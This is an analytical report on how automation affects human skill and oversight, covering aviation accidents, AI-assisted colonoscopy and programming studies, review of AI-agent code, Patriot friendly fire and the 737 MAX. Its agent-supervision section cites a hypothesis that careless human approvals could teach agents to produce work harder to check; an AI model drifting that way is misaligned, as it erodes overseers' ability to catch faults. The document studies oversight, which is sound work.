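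The stall warning then made things worse. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it. The warning depended on a measurement of the wing's angle, which the system rejected as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the measured speed dropped below that and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose, the angle measurement became valid again and the warning came back. A confused crew could think that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

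Practice at high altitude might have prevented the climb that led to flight 447's stall. It is much less clear that practice would have helped the crew recognise the stall, given how the warning was behaving. Other crews in similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control, so the situation was survivable, but those events do not show which of the four difficulties explains why the crew of flight 447 lost control.

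The results from the 747 simulator suggest that the difficulty was not unique to the Air France crew. All the airspeed readings in the simulator were wrong in the same way, and half of the pilots came close to stalling at least four times. They knew they were taking part in an experiment, so they had less reason to be surprised than the Air France crew, and they had no misleading stall warning to deal with.

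### How much airline pilots fly by hand today

The FAA describes pilots who usually fly by hand only around takeoff and landing, but it doesn't say for how many minutes, and better figures are hard to find. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. The FAA also had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation kept up their manual flying.

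Gan and Gan still rely on the simulator studies published between 2010 and 2016 for evidence on how well pilots fly. They conclude that these studies document weaker unaided performance but don't show that a change in practice caused it. The largest study, which compared short-haul and long-haul pilots, used flights from 2011 and 2013, so its data are more than a decade old.

Pilots' skills may have improved since then because regulators have encouraged more hand-flying, or declined as people who learned on less automated aircraft retire. The 2025 review of skill decay gives a clearer picture of how quickly people forget skills in general, but it doesn't show which of these has happened, because that depends on how much today's pilots practise.

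Professionals are much less hesitant. Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, said in The New Indian Express' "Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills" (2026) that pilots rely too much on automation and are gradually losing their manual skills. In support, he recalled a discussion 15 years earlier in which the head of the Flight Safety Foundation quoted an FAA official on the subject. His view deserves some weight because instructors watch many pilots fly, but he offered no measurements, and instructors are likely to remember the pilots who struggled.

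*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence in a test of basic instrument flying. But a single low score does not show how well the same pilots flew when they first qualified.

Airlines could track the same pilots over several years and compare how much they fly by hand with how well they do on proficiency checks. Flight recorders can log when the autopilot is off, and pilots already take regular checks in simulators. The comparison could show whether pilots who flew less by hand became worse at it, and whether their navigation and diagnosis declined before their handling did. The checks would also need to include unexpected, gradual problems, such as an altimeter slowly becoming inaccurate, because a pilot's response to an engine failure he has prepared for reveals little about how he would handle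 them.

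## What AI assistance does to doctors' and programmers' skills

An autopilot does some of a pilot's manual work, whereas much of the AI now used in hospitals and offices helps with judgement and leaves the manual work to the user. The findings on pilots may therefore not apply to people who use this kind of AI. In an AI-assisted colonoscopy, for instance, the doctor still steers a camera through the patient's bowel and removes any polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The software only draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

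An AI tool that helps doctors find polyps could do harm in three ways. A doctor may do worse work while it is on because she accepts its mistakes, as physicians in Pakistan did when Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. She may rely on it for so long that she finds fewer polyps when it is off (deskilling). Or she may train with it from the start and never learn to find polyps reliably by herself (never-skilling).

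Testing the same doctors before and after they use the tool can reveal deskilling but not never-skilling, because people who never learned a skill have none to lose. To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who learned with the tool to people who learned without it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported what they believed was the first evidence that using AI might make doctors worse at work that affects patients. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software as part of a trial that randomly switched it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They excluded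 the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

All 19 doctors were experienced. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Before the doctors had the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) on days when they worked without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be anywhere from slight to more than a third of the original rate.

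The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. Both were too rare to reveal a modest change, but if the doctors did miss more growths, the additional ones were probably mostly smaller or less advanced adenomas.

### Other explanations for the fall

Adenoma detection may have fallen because the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, which gave the centres room to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than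 a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The colonoscopies with AI give some support to this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent when the same doctors worked without AI a few months earlier. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be lower both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the doctors' own detection had got worse and the software only partly made up for it. They add that earlier randomised trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, since doctors in the comparison groups were also using it on other patients. The figures fit either account, and the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent was not statistically significant after adjustment.

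Luck may also have inflated the starting rates. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. There is no obvious reason why software should damage women's skills more than men's. But a group with unusually good results for three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if its skills don't change, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centres with high rates, but it does not easily explain why the rate fell at all four.

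Even if the fall was real, lack of practice is a poor explanation for it. The software was off for almost half of the later colonoscopies, so the doctors still performed 648 without it, compared with 795 in the earlier period. In the 2025 review of skill decay, even people who stopped using a procedure altogether took months to lose half their gains in accuracy. Doctors with decades of experience would be unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate in about three months while they were still practising.

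Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks may search less widely even when it is off. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and she might break the habit much faster than she could relearn a skill.

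In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation". When software reliably points out polyps, doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argued that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish study found no other part of the work that had improved. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might never develop the search pattern of a good endoscopist. Budzyń and two of his colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

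### What later colonoscopy studies found

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre for three years after it installed detection software in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with the software and 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection did not decline in the rooms without software. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent maintained a higher rate without the software, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

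An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the software. It wrongly stated that the fall in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced doctors; the study included none. Doctors could also have improved for ordinary reasons over three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

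A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after they lose AI assistance (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven of the doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

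| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate seems to have stayed partly higher afterwards, but the patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely. After adjustment, the rate was almost the same as in the first phase. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any point. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced endoscopists, also found no additional benefit from AI, so experts may have less reason to depend on it.

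Pedersen and colleagues concluded that there was neither deskilling nor lasting improvement, but their confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent, but a fall of three or four points could fit both studies' results.

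The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. This would make sense if AI had changed the doctors' habits of attention but not their underlying skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers.

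The Norwegian trial provides less evidence about never-skilling. The less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve between the first phase and the last, which for them were 17 months apart on average. They may already have reached their plateau, or the software may have taken over searching they would otherwise have learned from. Telling which would require a comparison with similar trainees who worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven also performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

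### A trial with programmers

Such a comparison is easier with programmers, because researchers can give them all something new to learn on the same day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. One group, chosen at random, had an AI assistant, and the other wrote the code by hand. Everyone then took a quiz on the library.

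Anthropic, the AI company both researchers are associated with, reports that the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), which implies a sample of about 50 people. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the sample is too small to measure the gap precisely. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

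The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because the researchers considered these the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code. The gap was largest on debugging. This is a concern for employers who plan to have beginners check an AI's work, since those beginners may learn least about recognising when code is wrong and why.

Learning depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns, and people learned well in the three where they kept thinking about the code. For example, a programmer might ask why the library handles an error in a particular way, then write the next part herself. Those who handed over the whole task gained some speed but learned less about the library. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.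 The trial is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning on average, but weaker evidence that telling people to ask more questions would prevent this.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". "Slower" is wrong, because the group with AI took no longer. "Dumber" goes too far, because nobody in the trial lost a skill they already had, and a quiz soon after the work cannot show whether those with AI would catch up after a few months of using the library. The result is a small example of what never-skilling would look like if it continued for years.

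*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, using records from 2018 to 2025 of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming practice website. Yao distinguishes people who use AI in place of practice from those who use it to practise better. Both can submit the same correct program, although only the second group may be able to write it unaided. The study linked these records to the rosters of two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying rounds for such contests admit people who used AI to practise better and exclude those who used it in place of practice. They do not prove it, since strong programmers may also be the ones who choose to practise. But if the idea is right, an employer who judges junior staff by the code they submit could easily miss a difference in skill.

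### Beginners can still produce more

AI can still help beginners do the job. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, finished 55.8 per cent faster. The researchers thought such tools could help people move into software careers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, puts novices' productivity gains at 30 to 40 per cent but also reports signs that their skills decline.

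AI may also let people attempt work that they could not do before. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 per cent described work previously beyond their reach. The survey relied on the developers' own accounts and did not check how well they did the work. Someone who builds an app in an unfamiliar language has gained something, but may struggle to judge whether the AI built it properly.

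The most detailed figures on output come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months.

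The firm came close to its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with continued use, reaching double its original level only after about nine months. Gains did not differ significantly between junior and senior staff. By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored. Counting only the changes that were eventually merged barely altered the results, so the gains did not come simply from developers submitting work that nobody accepted.

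Measured quality also stayed about the same. Developers were no more likely than before to reverse or fix a change after merging it. This is substantial evidence that heavy use of AI need not quickly ruin the work, though with twice the output, the same rate still means about twice as many changes to reverse. The firm was also enthusiastic about AI and had unlimited budgets for it, and He and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound.

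The results do not contradict Shen and Tamkin's, because the company measured what developers produced with AI, while the trial tested what people knew without it. A firm whose staff always have AI might reasonably care only about output, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the AI's code. The quiz suggests that people who learned with AI may be less prepared to do that.

### Supervising AI agents

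By the end of He and colleagues' study, many developers were supervising AI agents, which carry out a series of steps, such as editing files and running tests, with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment. The evidence for its main claims varies a good deal.

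| Claim | Evidence the paper offers | Does it come from supervisors of agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan or assuming that code is right if it passes tests | Research on experienced developers overseeing coding agents | Yes, but it describes their behaviour, not a decline in their ability |
| Supervising agents is dull, and attention drifts | Developers' own accounts | Yes, without measurement |
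| Using AI weakens critical thinking | Studies of people using AI, including one of brain activity during essay writing | Mostly no |
| Supervisors lose track of the situation and are unready to step in | Bainbridge, Endsley and other work on older automation | No, this is mainly an analogy |
| Careless approvals teach agents to produce work that is harder to check | Reasoning from how developers train AI on human feedback | No, the paper presents it as a possible effect |

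The central claim depends mostly on the lower half of the table. To establish it directly, researchers would have to test the same people's ability to find faults before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who had not done so. The brain study can't replace such a test, because lower connectivity between brain regions while someone writes an essay with AI may mean only that they are doing less of the work, not that they have become less able to do it.

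The analogy with older automation is still worth taking seriously, because a developer who approves an agent's changes all day has much in common with the people who approved an expert system's navigation decisions in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. But the differences could make oversight either easier or harder. A reviewer can usually spend an hour reading code, whereas a pilot has to act in seconds. But an agent can produce far more material than an autopilot, and any line of it may contain a fault.

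Mitchell and colleagues also treat the user of an agent and its overseer as the same person. This is accurate for many developers, but it mixes two possible reasons a programmer may get worse at finding faults. She may lose the skill because she no longer writes code, or she may become inattentive from approving an agent's work all day. If the first reason is correct, a reviewer who programs by hand in the morning might suffer little harm from supervising agents in the afternoon.

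*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides better direct evidence on how much people check. It examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80 per cent of changes with no detectable use of AI were formally reviewed by someone other than the author, roughly the same as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for changes with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific users accounted for it.

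Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", the contributors who use agents most heavily. Humans reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests across the whole sample, or about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so much of the difference existed before they had agents. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, a sign of reduced attention according to the study.

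*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code submitted about two-thirds of these, and they got approval faster and with less scrutiny than even core members did. This is more worrying than a low review rate among trusted colleagues, because one would expect outsiders' work to need more checking.

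By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people, and took this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. But comments are an uncertain measure of human attention, since review bots wrote about half of them at the company He and colleagues studied. The agents' pull requests were also merged faster, perhaps because people gave the agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

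He and his colleagues excluded bots from their comment counts and found that human reviewers were struggling to keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review.

This was complacency only if the changes needed more checking than they got. The flat rates of reversals and fixes suggest that the company needed less human review, at least while automated reviewers did the rest. But developers reverse or fix a change only if somebody notices a fault in it, and reviewers who approve changes without reading them will notice few faults.

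## Three cases of limited training on automated systems

A software company can usually reverse a bad change that a reviewer approved without reading, but the crew of a missile battery, an airliner or a warship often can't undo a mistake. After accidents involving all three, investigators have asked whether the crews knew enough about their systems.

The same four questions are useful in each case: what the machine did, what the organisation assumed about training, what happened, and how much of the harm better training could have prevented. The last question has no certain answer, because each accident had several causes and removing any one of them might have prevented it.

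### Patriot air defence in Iraq

The American Patriot system finds aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by how they fly, and guides its own missiles to the target. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes differ in the same way as levels five and six of Sheridan's scale.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an engineer told him the manufacturer had adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Breaking Defense points out that almost everything on Safeguard's radar screens would have been hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

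The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident in the system after the war, then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. He does not say how long the courses had been before. He also does not show that the Army cut training because it thought automation had made expertise unnecessary, although that motive would fit the belief that Woods and Sarter called a myth.

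The remaining training was narrow. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that for 12 years the officers in charge of firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". Officers who had joined since 1991 may never have learned those skills.

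The crews also did not know that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had revealed the problem, but the developers did not fully correct it in later software, and nobody covered it in the crews' training.

### Two aircraft in eleven engagements

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On the screen, it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew checked for a signal from the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have replied automatically, but received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

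The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but a board of inquiry found faults in most of the arrangements around them, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq had, and was so broad that an aircraft in an ordinary descent could match it. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who set the aircraft's return route had not allowed for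 the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The board called the crew "fully trained", but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and did not focus on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

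After this shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode and keep tracking, but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile reached the place where the target should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker, and hit it, killing the pilot.

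The order was a mode error. In semi-automatic mode it would have done what the director intended, because someone would still have had to authorise the shot. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or, under pressure, forgot what the order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight.

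These two engagements were 18 per cent of the 11 that American Patriot units made in the war. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those to be successes and the ninth a probable success, and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall.

The 18 per cent figure is the share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft, not the chance that Patriot would fire at one flying past. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 20,000 for each aircraft that Patriot shot down. But with only nine real missiles among all those flights, a substantial share of the alarms from even a very accurate system would have been false. If Patriot had mistaken just one flight in 4,500 for a missile, its crews would have seen as many false missiles as real ones. A crew could therefore have been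 wrong to trust a missile alarm even if the system seldom made mistakes.

### What the inquiries said about the crews

The US Army's board of inquiry criticised training more harshly than the British board did. Its reports are classified, but Hawley quotes its criticism that Patriot training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". It considered the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Army evaluations tested whether crews could perform the drills, so crews who did well had good reason to think they were ready for combat. Crews could learn from drills what to do when the symbol for a missile appeared, but the crew that shot down the Tornado needed to judge whether the symbol was right.

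The Defense Science Board began with the technical failures. The main identification system had performed very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships could not reliably share what they detected. The board then turned to Patriot's largely automatic operation and to operators who had learned to trust it. It wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. In a passage that Hawley quotes from the full report, it advised that crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

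The board also accepted that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design. This limits how much training should teach crews to hesitate. If the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting to see whether the computer changed its classification could have killed the crew. Crews needed to judge when they had time to wait, which is much harder to teach than either speed or caution.

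Better training might have saved the Tornado. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have held fire for a few more seconds, or wondered why Iraq would have such a missile. But they would still have had no air picture and no reply from the aircraft. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, argues that they would have been more likely to overrule the computer if they had known that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's identification equipment was working. Training could not have given them that information. The British inquiry concluded that a reply from the Tornado's own equipment would have prevented the engagement. The British minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004).

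The case for training is stronger with the F/A-18, because the director needed to remember only one fact about how the launchers and the automatic mode worked together. But a designer could also have removed the hazard, and the Army later did. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature that lets batteries keep their launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Crews still needed training. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each design change altered how crews used the system, and so gave them something new to learn.

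### How long other organisations take

In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues compared the Army's training time for Patriot crews with the training time for two similar jobs. The American figures are estimates based on conversations with people who knew the system.

| Job | Time to qualify | How the time is spent |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months on the job |
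| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months | Nearly 5 months of courses, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | About 15 months of courses and at least 16 months in a unit |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years of apprenticeship |

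En route controllers direct aircraft between airports. Their academy had roughly two instructors for every student, and controllers later qualified by showing they could do the job, not by completing a fixed number of hours. Israeli officers started as junior operators, and the best sergeants became officer candidates. They took periodic practical examinations after qualifying, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

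The actual gap is slightly smaller because the Israeli total includes a three-month basic course for officers, while the American total counts only the Patriot part of the equivalent course. Much of the Israeli and controller time is also supervised work in a unit rather than instruction. Even without the basic course, an Israeli officer spent more than three times as long as an American officer preparing for nearly the same job on the same weapon.

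The comparison shows that other organisations thought such work needed much more preparation. Hawley and colleagues had no figures on how often Israeli crews misjudged a target, so the comparison does not show that the extra months prevented mistakes. They did not claim that either organisation had found the right length of training, and asked for research to settle it.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot crews now practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications, but that their training was not substantially longer. Soldiers also moved to other posts before they became proficient. Crews in tests of new software still made similar errors when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, had already reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. His view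 carries particular weight because his job was to test the weapon, whereas Hawley had spent decades arguing for better training.

### Friendly fire since then

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both jets came from the aircraft carrier it was sailing with. Nobody died. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a US Navy investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

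The ship had again failed to identify friendly aircraft. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the combat centre and did not know that the recognition equipment had malfunctioned. The returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, although other data should have shown that they were friendly. An experienced crew might have put those data together, but somebody could also have told the new shift about the fault at the handover.

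In its summary, the U.S. Navy criticises a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group. Janes quotes the other causes as a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. These failures arose because people had practised too little together, and a longer individual course on the ship's radar would not have corrected them. The Patriot battery had a similar weakness because it was fighting almost cut off from its headquarters.

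Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in early March 2026. SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter apparently shot them down and that the investigation was still under way. If a pilot fired at all three, the incident may have little to do with supervising an automated system.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that thousands of pilots already flew. Its MCAS software was designed to push the nose down automatically near a stall. Boeing had not told pilots about it, so they could hardly supervise it.

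According to a 2020 report by a transport committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. That would save airlines the cost of simulators and of taking crews off scheduled flights, and make the MAX easier to sell against its Airbus rival. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training.

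Boeing claimed that the new aircraft would feel so much like the old one that pilots would have little to learn. This differs from the assumption that Woods and Sarter criticised, because Boeing did not claim that pilots could know less because MCAS did the difficult work for them. But the result for an airline was the same, a more automated aircraft with almost no additional training.

The aim also affected what Boeing disclosed. The committee found notes from 2013 in which Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In 2016 the company's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. By then Boeing had extended the software from rare high-speed manoeuvres to ordinary low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided on training did not know this and approved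 a short computer-based course. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had misled those officials. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, who did not counter it as strongly. The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motors that MCAS used to move the tail and flew on to their destination.

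The earlier flight is the best evidence that a crew could survive the fault without having heard of MCAS. Its crew used switches from an existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", in which the horizontal tail surface moves when it should not. Boeing had assumed that any crew would recognise the problem and do the same within seconds. But a runaway stabiliser typically moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped and started again. The NTSB also pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic.

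After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Neither required simulator practice. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX suffered a similar sensor failure shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the electric motors, but they had left the engines at take-off power, and at that speed the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. After the motors came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

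The Ethiopian crash suggests that telling pilots about MCAS was not enough. They also needed to know to control their speed and trim the nose back up before switching off the trim motors. They could have learned this in a simulator that accurately reproduced the force needed to turn the trim wheel. When Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS, the NTSB agreed that the software was a cause but objected that the investigators had neglected how the crew managed thrust and trim. The NTSB thought the crew could have recovered with appropriate handling.

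Even so, the design fault seems to have been decisive. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Training can only reduce the share of crews who fail to cope. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 flights over the life of a fleet suffer a false activation. If training cuts the share of crews who lose control from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the number of crashes falls from 20 to two. Software that ignores a reading when the sensors disagree prevents nearly all of the 200 emergencies. Soon after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly.

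Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 but required both software changes and pilot training. The revised software compares the readings from the two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a steep angle, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Every MAX pilot also had to complete simulator training that covered MCAS and the manual trim wheel. Because the FAA required both changes at the same time, the aircraft's later record cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the training.

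The decision to avoid simulator training may have done its greatest harm before any pilot flew a MAX. A proper training programme would have required Boeing to explain MCAS to instructors and to the FAA officials responsible for training, any of whom might have asked what would happen if the sensor failed.

### US Navy officers and the USS *John S. McCain*

In 2003 the US Navy closed its classroom course for new surface warfare officers, who stand watch on the bridge and learn to command ships. The course had lasted several months, and officers had taken it before joining their first ship. The Navy replaced the instructors with a set of compact discs for officers to study on a computer on board, and expected them to learn the rest on the job from more senior officers.

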